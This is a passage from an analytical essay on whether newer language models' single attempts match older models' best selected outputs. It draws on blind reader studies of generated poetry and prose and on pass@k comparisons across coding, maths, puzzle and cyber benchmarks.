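The comparison shows that much smaller models were capable of some things that seemed new in GPT-3, but not that they were capable of all of them. The tests were mostly short exercises with a fixed set of answers, and BERT can't write a story or a web page. The essay was also an unfinished draft from July 2021. When nostalgebraist published it that November, they added a note at the top saying they no longer fully supported some of its claims. In another note, they conceded that a March 2021 paper they hadn't read when writing the draft already described a better way to test GPT models than ordinary prompting.

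Some of the forecast has held up well. Branwen's screening ratio improved between GPT-2 and GPT-3 as de-noising predicts, since the largest GPT-2 wrote good poems, but only once in 50 or 100 tries. The dining table and lemonade examples also fit the forecast. Language models now draft, translate and summarise routine text on a very large scale, as nostalgebraist expected.

The prediction about reasoning has not held up. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people nearly five hours. Such tasks require an agent to plan, test its own work and recover from mistakes, and nothing in the GPT-2 showcase resembles this. OpenAI's eight samples were news, fiction, essays and a speech, and its other examples had GPT-2 answer questions about a passage or attempt a translation. None showed a working web page built from a description or a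 parody that kept one writer's plot and borrowed another's style, both of which GPT-3 produced. Branwen reported never having seen such a parody from GPT-2. GPT-3 could also pick up a newly invented rule from a few examples in the prompt.

One defence of the forecast is that it never received a fair test, because nostalgebraist was writing about larger models and developers have since changed much more than size. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, Branwen predicted that parameter counts for the standard kind of model would stop growing, and expected large gains from letting models reason in writing and from training them on their own best answers. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the forecast to predict what the next models would do.

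The other reply is that GPT-2 may have had latent forms of these abilities that its showcase didn't display. But GPT-2 gives every possible text some probability, so the forecast can't be refuted unless this reply has a limit, such as requiring GPT-2 to succeed at least once in a million attempts.

Even with such a limit, a more dependable ability is hard to tell from a new one on long tasks. Suppose a task has thirty steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right half the time. It will finish about once in a billion attempts. A later model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 74% of the time. Each step has only been de-noised, in nostalgebraist's sense, but someone who had read a million of the first model's attempts would almost certainly have found no finished task to showcase.

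## Blind tests of selected and unselected text

Branwen's screening ratios came from one reader who knew which model had written each poem. In a blind test, readers who don't know where a text came from guess whether a person or a machine wrote it, or say how much they like it. The ideal test of the generational claim would show the same readers an old model's selected texts and a new model's unselected ones, written to the same prompts. The studies below instead compared machine text with human writing, so their results can be compared with each other only through the human writing, which differed from study to study.

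In a typical test, people wrote half of the texts, so a reader who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. Accuracy near 50% means that readers can barely tell the machine text from the human text.

### Poems by GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Köbis and Mossink (2020) tested the effect of selection directly in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*. They gave the full-size GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several continuations of each. One group of readers got the continuation that the two researchers agreed was best for each opening, and another got one drawn at random from the same outputs. Each reader saw ten pairs, each with a professional's poem and a GPT-2 poem that shared its opening, and could earn €0.50 for telling which was which.

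The 89 readers who saw randomly drawn poems were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the 96 who saw selected poems. Selection made the poems much harder to detect, but perhaps not undetectable. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 50% to 58%, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis favoured guessing over some ability to detect the poems by less than two to one. The researchers don't report how many continuations they chose from.

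Another 384 readers chose the poem they liked better from each pair. They preferred the professional's poem 67% of the time when GPT-2's poem was random and 62% of the time when it was selected. Telling half of these readers which poem was human made no significant difference. GPT-2's selected poems came close to passing for human, but readers still preferred the professionals' poems more often.

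Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested unselected poems from a later model. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five results for each, without giving the model feedback or further instructions. Each of 1,634 readers then judged ten poems, five by one of the poets and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly but reliably worse than guessing.

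Before collecting their data, Porter and Machery registered a prediction that readers would do no better than chance. They explain that they expected ChatGPT's poems to be at least as good as the best ones Köbis and Mossink had picked from GPT-2. This forecast applied the generational claim, and the result bore it out. But the original GPT-3 came between the two models, and ChatGPT had also had post-training, so the result supports the claim that typical output eventually matches an earlier model's best, but not that it does so in the very next model.

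The two tests differed in format, and Porter and Machery's was harder for readers because they judged poems singly instead of in pairs. A standard model of such judgments can correct for this. Suppose each poem gives the reader an impression of how human it is, these impressions follow bell curves with equal spread, and the averages for human and machine poems are d standard deviations apart. An unbiased reader's accuracy is then

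Φ(d / √2) for pairs and Φ(d / 2) for single poems,

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its mean. The random GPT-2 poems have a d of 0.56, and the selected ones 0.13. In Porter and Machery's format, readers would have been right about 61% of the time on the random poems and 53% on the selected ones. The change of format therefore can't explain why ChatGPT's poems did better than both.

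The readers' preferences changed even more. Porter and Machery had 696 other readers rate ten poems, one for each poet, on 14 seven-point scales. ChatGPT's five poems scored about one point higher for overall quality than the poets' five, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. By the formula for pairs, a poem with that advantage would be preferred to a human poem about 68% of the time, whereas GPT-2's selected poems were preferred 38% of the time. Each of ChatGPT's poems scored higher for overall quality than every human poem. If authorship made no difference, that would happen once in 252 times, although ten poems are still a small sample.

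ChatGPT's advantage came partly from the human poems it was compared with. Porter and Machery left out each poet's ten most popular poems, and nine in ten of their first group of readers read poetry a few times a year at most. Explaining their guesses, those readers used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about the human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's. One of the human poems, T. S. Eliot's satire of a defunct Boston newspaper, is hard to enjoy without notes. The quality of the human poems also seems to have mattered for GPT-2. In an earlier experiment, Köbis and Mossink fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 on poetry and matched selected poems from it against poems that online participants had written in a session of about 11 minutes. The smaller model's poems won 43% of the contests, a higher share than the larger model's poems won against those of professional poets.

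### News, stories and recipes

The evidence on news is harder to compare because the earlier study didn't measure detection the same way. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested three sizes of GPT-2. One of the three researchers worked at OpenAI, which had given them early access to the model. In their first experiment, GPT-2 continued the opening sentence or two of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. About 1,500 online participants, roughly 500 per model size, each read either a GPT-2 version or the original and rated its credibility.

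Kreps and colleagues deliberately selected the GPT-2 stories to learn what a propagandist with time to spare could achieve. They looked for correct grammar, accurate facts and a consistent subject, and discarded the least credible outputs. One rejected story drifted from Kim Jong Un to Easter cakes. But the selection can't have been very strict for the smallest model. The errors they say they filtered out include making congressman Ted Lieu the chair of a nonexistent committee and taking "DPRK" for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, yet both appear in stories they list among those shown to readers.

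The researchers concluded that people are largely unable to tell such stories from human ones. However, a credibility rating has no score that corresponds to guessing, and readers may find a false story credible or a true one dubious. The GPT-2 versions also began with real sentences from the *Times*, which gave them some of their credibility.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether readers could tell the model's news articles from real ones. The researchers gave the model three earlier news articles as examples and had it write articles of about 200 words. Readers judged correctly about 52% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. They were right 55% of the time with articles from a version with 13 billion parameters. With articles that the researchers had made bad on purpose, they were right about 86% of the time, so they weren't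 answering at random.

That result supports the generational claim only if nobody picked the GPT-3 articles for quality. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, provide safer evidence because they give a sampling rule. They generated 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes with each of GPT-2 and GPT-3, using three human examples in each prompt and a temperature of 0.7. They used only texts of at least 100 words and cut each one at the end of the sentence containing its 100th word. They replaced nine GPT-2 stories and two GPT-3 stories that had copied more than 80% of an example, but they didn't choose among the rest. Each of 780 readers judged five texts, a mix of human-written texts and texts from one model.

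| Kind of text | Readers' accuracy with GPT-2 | Readers' accuracy with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| Local news | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

We can use the formulas above to compare this improvement with the effect of selection. For poems, picking the best GPT-2 output reduced d, the gap between human and machine text, by 0.43 standard deviations. For stories, replacing GPT-2 with GPT-3 reduced it by about 0.7, from 0.61 to slightly below zero. The reductions for news and recipes were smaller, about 0.3 and 0.25, but GPT-2's gap there was already small, leaving little room for improvement. The comparison is rough because it sets poems against prose and doesn't correct for readers' tendency to answer "human", which they did about two thirds of the time in the GPT-3 test.

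Still, they come closest to testing the immediate reading. The table below compares selected text from an earlier model with unselected text from a later one. Percentages are readers' accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Comparison | Earlier model, selected | Later model, unselected | Support for the generational claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, detection | GPT-2: 53.7% | ChatGPT 3.5: 46.6% | Yes, on the eventual reading |
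| Poems, preference | GPT-2: won 38% of contests with professionals | ChatGPT 3.5: rated about one point in seven above famous poets | Yes, for readers who seldom read poetry |
| GPT-2 poems and GPT-3 stories, detection | GPT-2: 53.7% | GPT-3: 48% | Weak, because the genres differ |
| News | GPT-2: credibility ratings only | GPT-3: 51% | Undecided, because the measures differ |

No pair contradicts the claim, but only the two poetry comparisons clearly support it, and both use the same pair of models. All the selected samples came from GPT-2, so the studies can't show whether later models' typical output matched the best samples of GPT-3, which were much better than GPT-2's.

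### Passing for human and writing well

Once readers can only guess which texts are human, a detection test can no longer show that one model is closer to human writing than another. An adequate text and a superb one can then get the same score. The human texts may also be poor. Clark and colleagues took their human stories from Reddit posts without filtering them for quality, so a GPT-3 story could pass for human without being good.

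*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a paper on Czech poetry, describes an earlier experiment in which readers couldn't tell human haiku from machine haiku. They still rated machine haiku produced with human intervention the most beautiful. Selection or editing can thus improve poems that already pass for human, and a detection score can miss that improvement.

Readers may also rely on the wrong cues. When Clark and colleagues classified the reasons readers gave in the GPT-3 test, 47% of the labels concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. GPT-3 rarely made spelling or grammar mistakes, so those cues no longer worked. Some readers took formal language as a sign of a machine, while others took it as a sign of a person. The researchers then tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 new readers. The best, practice on three texts with the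 answers explained, raised accuracy to only 55%. *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers who ran the North Korea experiment, reports that readers noticed factual and grammatical errors and still concluded that the stories were authentic.

Porter and Machery think that readers took their enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a human wrote it. The readers expected to like human poems better, but found ChatGPT's easier to follow. In support of this, machine poems were no longer more likely to pass for human once the researchers controlled for readers' ratings of the poems. If they are right, the 46.6% accuracy partly reflects how accessible the poems were. Accessibility is a merit, but a curator like Branwen was selecting for wit and surprise instead.

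Ernest Davis, whose tests of GPT-3 with nonsense questions were described earlier, criticized the same poems in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). His judgment is compatible with the readers' ratings, because a banal poem can please someone who reads little poetry and can pass for a person's work. The difference still matters for the generational claim, because testing it requires equally demanding judges for the old and new samples.

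Detection rates also vary widely with the set-up. Clark and colleagues' readers were right 57% of the time about GPT-2's news. Workers from the same online marketplace were right 73.6% of the time in *Show, Write, and Retrieve* (2021), which used different news articles and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task. That difference is larger than the one Clark and colleagues found between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so comparing figures across studies could make a new model look better or worse than an old one for reasons unrelated to either model.

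Length is one possible reason, but its effect isn't consistent. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that people identify machine text more easily in longer passages, possibly because contradictions take time to appear, as they did in the unicorn story. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* found the opposite for answers to open-ended survey questions, where each additional word lowered the odds of a correct identification by 6.1%. Readers in that study were right 76% of the time overall, so text from models of the ChatGPT era doesn't always pass for human. But *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, which reviews a wider range of experiments, finds that people could usually detect text from early models and often do no better than chance with newer ones.

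Such tests are also poor at revealing how similar a model's outputs are to one another. A reader may like all five ChatGPT poems in a test, and notice only after reading a hundred that they reuse the same few themes and rhymes. The Czech paper cites research that found machine poetry less diverse than human poetry in several respects. A curator chooses each piece in a showcase partly because it differs from the others, so a model that writes the same pleasant poem a hundred times can match the showcase's average quality but cannot replace it.

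### Expert readers

Expert readers can sometimes identify generated text. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, specialists in medicine and in the humanities could both identify essays by ChatGPT. Even the humanities specialists, who didn't know the medical content, could recognize the essays by their style. But *Creating a digital poet* (2026) found that trained readers did no better than chance with poems. The researchers showed 32 humanities students and 18 graduates six poems each, half by established poets and half by a model. The readers labelled the poets' work human 54% of the time and the model's 52%. Their average accuracy was 51%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 57%.

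However, the model had been through a poetry workshop before writing these poems, so they aren't typical of what a user would get from a single request. The study is better evidence of what elicitation can achieve, and it measured only whether the poems passed as human-written.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from graduate creative-writing programmes compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, and asked experts which text was better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a contest with the same number of writers and authors. The organisers of that contest took the human entries seriously. They paid the writers $75 for each excerpt, set no time limit, and gave them 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and detailed instructions about the content.

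In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's blind comparisons, the 28 expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time when the models were only prompted. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the models' writing 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred the models' writing in both conditions.

In the first result, from 2025, experts usually preferred a trained writer's imitation of a literary author to a prompted model's. This counts against typical output even if someone picked the models' entries, since competent picking would only have helped them. The result for fine-tuned models is more favourable, but few users have a model trained on the complete works of the author they want to imitate. It also depends more on how the entries were chosen, because a modest advantage from selection could account for a win rate of 62%. By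 the formula for pairs, that rate corresponds to a lead of 0.43 standard deviations, which is also the amount that Köbis and Mossink's selection gained for GPT-2's poems in the detection test.

Whether unselected output compares well with human writing now depends on the judge. Lay readers have preferred it to the work of famous poets and trained writers, while experts have preferred it only when the model was specially trained. Both tests predate the models released since the spring of 2026, which may do better. They also used excerpts, and a model that can imitate a novelist for a page may still fail to sustain a plot over a whole book.

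Neither contest included an older model's best work. A prompted model could lose to a trained writer four times in five and still beat anything that GPT-2 or GPT-3 ever produced. To test this, researchers could take the GPT-3 poems that Branwen published, ask a current assistant once for a poem on each subject, and have poetry editors choose between the two without knowing their source. About 200 independent judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. The researchers would need many different poems, because two editors' judgments of the same pair aren't independent evidence about the models.

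## Success in many attempts and later success in one, on tasks that can be checked

A test suite or proof checker applies the same standard to an old model's output and a new one's, whereas readers disagree about how good a poem is. Researchers can therefore compare the earlier model's pass@k with the later model's pass@1 on the same tasks and count the months between the two models.

In each row below, a later model reached in a single attempt a score that an earlier model had needed several attempts to reach. The months are counted from the earlier model's announcement to the later one's.

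| Tasks | Earlier result over several attempts | Later result in one attempt | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 short programs | GPT-J, 100 attempts: 27.7% | Codex: 28.8% | 1 |
| ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles | GPT-4o, 2,048 programs per puzzle: 43% | o3: 53% | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 48 research-level maths problems | GPT-5 Pro, 2 attempts: 17% | Gemini 3 Pro: 19% | 3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Every model before GPT-5.4, all attempts: 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro: 38% | 3, counted from GPT-5.2 Pro |
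| Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6, 10 attempts: 22 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 22 steps on average | 2 |

A table of matches omits benchmarks where no later model has caught up yet, so it shows that short lags occur but not how common they are. For comparison, the most trustworthy estimate from METR's data was a lag of four to five months for the best of ten attempts.

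### Where one attempt caught up with many

HumanEval, the set of problems on which OpenAI tested Codex, gives the shortest lag and the weakest support for the claim. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, came out about a month before Codex. Chen and colleagues found that it solved 11.6% of the problems with one attempt at each and 27.7% with a hundred, which was just below Codex's score with one. But the two models had very different training data. Only 8% of GPT-J's training text was code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, while Codex had further training on 159 gigabytes of Python. A version of Codex with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters did about as well as GPT-J. The comparison therefore mostly shows the effect of specialized training, rather than of progress from one generation of models to the next.

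The simulated network attack is a cleaner comparison, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both models on the same exercise with the same limits. AISI built the exercise, which runs from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models, the latest released in February 2026, and reports a best single run of 22 steps. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, attributes that run to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and puts the model's worst run at 11 steps and its average at 15.6. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its average matched the earlier model's best of ten, as the immediate reading of the generational claim predicts.

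However, a typical run may have completed fewer steps than the average of 22. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Its median run may have fallen short of Opus 4.6's best, in which case the claim fails on the strict definition of typical output. The later steps are also harder. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 14 hours for all 32 steps, but only about 6 for the first 22.

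FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check, allows a comparison problem by problem. It is run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, or nine problems, which is one more than GPT-5 Pro's two runs combined. That difference could easily be luck.

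GPT-5.4 provides stronger evidence. The percentages in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* imply that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems in one run, including one that no model had solved before. The standard version of GPT-5.4 solved another new one in further runs, which brought the number ever solved to 20. Earlier models had therefore solved 18 problems across all their runs, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of those. This overlap matters because a successor could match the old total by solving different problems.

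The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles took longer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o alone scored 5% on one set of these puzzles and 9% on another. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and checked whether each reproduced the example pairs. This check needs no answer key, since the examples come with the puzzle. He also had GPT-4o debug the most promising programs, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives his score as 43%, with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

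Some of that success came from the search itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says that brute force without any AI can solve at least half of the puzzles, but estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. GPT-4o wrote working programs often enough that one could be found among two thousand.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released four months after GPT-4o, scored only 18% and 21% on the same two sets, so the next model did not match Greenblatt's result. The later o3 did, scoring 53% at its medium setting in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At its low setting it fell just short, with 41%.

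### How many attempts a better model is worth

Another way to compare two models is to count the attempts the weaker one needs to match a single attempt by the stronger. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 fairly self-contained tasks, mostly bug fixes, from popular Python projects (*SWE-bench*, 2023). Each project's own tests decide whether a fix works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, tried each task 250 times. Each attempt was a whole session of searching the code, planning and editing, with about ten steps on average.

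DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. Brown and colleagues also compared the models using the same supporting software.

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |
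| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |

So Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worth fewer than five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and cost nearly five times as much as those five attempts did.

The 43% system was worth more. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the 250 attempts and found that the unsolved share of tasks falls roughly as k^(−0.12). Starting the curve at the measured single-attempt score gives

1 − pass@k ≈ 0.84 × k^(−0.12).

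This formula predicts 31% for five attempts and 57% for 250, both close to the measured scores. It also implies that about 26 attempts would match the 43% system. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves only about a quarter of the remaining tasks, so the target for a successor rises slowly. Going from 250 attempts to 25,000 would raise it from 56% to about 75%. Advocates of the generational claim don't specify n, but on tasks like these that omission matters less when n is already large.

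Using a larger model may be equivalent to multiplying the number of attempts by a fairly constant factor. Brown and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k for models of different sizes from the same family. The curves had nearly the same shape, with those of larger models shifted sideways. If the shapes were identical, the factor would be constant, so a model that matched a smaller model's 20 attempts with its first would need 5 attempts to match the smaller model's 100. A later model's first attempt would then succeed at least as often as an earlier model's best of n whenever the factor was at least n.

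This is a simplification, because Brown and colleagues found the pattern across model sizes, not successive generations, and on only two benchmarks. It also fails when the smaller model never succeeds. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, so multiplying their score of zero cannot predict the score of a later model that solves some.

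### Computation inside a single attempt

The amount of computation in one attempt can vary. GPT-5.4 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer than the standard GPT-5.4, solved 18 Tier 4 problems in its scored run. Epoch AI ran the standard version ten times at its highest setting, and it also solved 18 problems at least once. On this test, one attempt by the Pro version therefore solved as many problems as ten attempts by a standard model of the same generation. If the Pro version follows several lines of reasoning and chooses among them, it now does the selection that a person demonstrating the model used to do.

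The same question arises about o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Each sample took about 56,000 tokens in both tests, as much text as 56 of Greenblatt's programs if each program took 1,000 tokens. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning while another model judged them. The released o3 was a different model with less computation available, so these numbers apply only loosely to its 53%. Still, part of the 11-month lag is probably the time OpenAI took to build the search into the model.

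The software around a model also affects what counts as one attempt. On ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. With the standard software, the model loses some of that work partway through an attempt.

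ARC Prize concluded from o1 that no single benchmark score is objective when the amount of computation can vary. One remedy is to fix the budget, as AISI did when it allowed both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6 steps with that budget and 9.8 with only 10 million tokens. Comparing the 9.8 with Mythos Preview's 22 at 100 million tokens would show a gain of about 12 steps, nearly half of it due to the larger budget. One model may use more computation per token than another, but comparing models at equal tokens is still much fairer than counting only attempts.

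How much this objection matters depends on how the generational claim is used. A user who gets a good answer on the first try doesn't care how much reasoning went into it, provided the price is acceptable. But a researcher who wants to know whether training has made a rare success common should compare the models using the same amount of computation. Otherwise, the newer model's single answer may match the older model's best of many only because the newer model tries many solutions in its hidden reasoning.

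### Leaked answers and faulty tests

If a later model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training, it can match an earlier model's pass@k from memory, which makes the lag between success in many attempts and success in one look too short. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because solutions to existing problems were already on GitHub, where they collected Codex's training data. They then published HumanEval on GitHub, so any developer who later collected code there risked training on the test. SWE-bench has a similar weakness, since the original programmers' fixes are public.

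The ARC-AGI-1 comparison is also imperfect, because o3 may have practised the puzzle format and GPT-4o had not. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it included 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles in the o3 preview's training. The released o3 was not directly trained on them, but ARC Prize considers some indirect exposure likely. The 100 puzzles behind the 53% score are not public, so o3 probably hadn't memorised their answers.

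FrontierMath Tier 4 allows a check for leakage because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, it should have done better on the 28. It instead solved 25% of them and 55% of the other 20, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro did apparently solve its one new problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

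Faulty tests can distort the comparison even when nothing has leaked. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. If a wrong fix passes such a test one time in fifty, the effect on a single attempt is small, but 250 wrong attempts will include at least one pass more than 99% of the time. Unreliable tests therefore inflate pass@k much more than pass@1, which makes the old model's best look better than it was and the lag look longer. Brown and colleagues got similar results without the affected tasks, so the effect was small in this case.

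Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. The tiny model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of a sample of competition maths problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000 attempts. Some of those successes were probably guesses, since many of the answers are short numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3-8B, on easier problems, and judged more than 90% of them valid. This suggests that few of Llama's correct answers were guesses, but it isn't evidence about Pythia's.

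Tests can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues examined 122 competitive programming problems that came with Python solutions known to be correct. On 35 of them, at least one of those solutions failed the tests. Llama-3-70B solved 127 of 128 sampled grade-school maths problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the answer key was wrong for the remaining problem.

The results of an incomplete run can amount to a selection of the best samples, even if nobody picked them. At its high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. ARC Prize excluded the result from its leaderboard because o3 had returned too few answers. It also found that early answers were more often correct than later ones, so reporting the 82% would have meant showing the best samples.

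### Problems that no earlier attempt had solved

The total number of problems an old model solves over many attempts does not necessarily limit what the next models will solve, even when further attempts stop producing new solutions. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3, which are easier than Tier 4, to see where the number of solved problems would level off.

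| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

Each doubling added fewer solved problems than the one before, and the researcher estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50%. All available runs of all models had together solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI extrapolated from these runs that the limit for all current models was below 70%. Lucky guesses weren't a concern, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

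As a check, the researcher picked ten unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each one 100 more times. It solved none of them. This rules out the possibility that GPT-5 would solve many of the unsolved problems about once in fifty attempts, but it doesn't rule out rarer successes. Suppose each of the ten problems needed ten correct steps in a row, and GPT-5 got each step right half the time. A single attempt would then succeed once in 1,024 tries on average, and there would be a 38% chance that all 1,000 extra attempts failed.

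Trying a different system helped more than repeating the same one. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. A limit estimated by repeating one model with one set of tools therefore applies only to that combination, and a new tool can raise it without any new training.

Part of the apparent limit may also have come from errors in the answer key. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which it considered conservative. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected set, released in June, changed 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5, together more than 40% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). When the key is wrong,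 a model that answers correctly is marked wrong on every attempt and appears unable to solve the problem. Scores from before and after June 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, and the 57% can't serve as a precise target for later models.

Tier 4 shows more clearly that models can solve problems that none of their predecessors ever solved. By the time of GPT-5.4, in early 2026, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, or about 40 of the 41 problems left after the June correction removed seven. At least 20 of those 40 were problems that no model up to GPT-5.4 had solved in any run. The correction also changed 12 problems, some of which may have been impossible to answer as first worded. Even if all 12 were among the 20, Astra solved about eight unchanged problems that no model up to GPT-5.4 had solved. Leakage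 can't explain this either, because Astra missed only about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI.

Epoch AI proposed dividing future gains into problems that some model had already solved at least once, which would indicate better reliability, and problems that no model had solved. Gains on Tier 4 have included both kinds. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, including one that no model had solved before. By the time of Astra, at least half the solved problems were ones that no model had solved six months earlier, although models released in between may have solved some of them first.

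The network exercise showed the same pattern. Opus 4.6 never got past step 22, while Mythos Preview reached step 32 in three runs. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did so in six out of ten, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. In these two cases, the old model's best samples were closer to a minimum for the later models' results than to a prediction of them.

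### An unfinished test on open problems

A set of unsolved problems initially avoids most of these difficulties, since there are no answers to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced such a set in September. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős that he considered significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

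A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude Fable models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups, and reports that it solved five problems at least once.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
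| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts alone probably don't explain how Astra went from two solved problems to five. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the benchmark's budget would have cut all of them off. Astra might have solved only two problems no matter how many times Epoch AI repeated the $300 attempt. The five solved problems show what Astra could do with more money as well as more tries, and they don't replace its official score of 3%.

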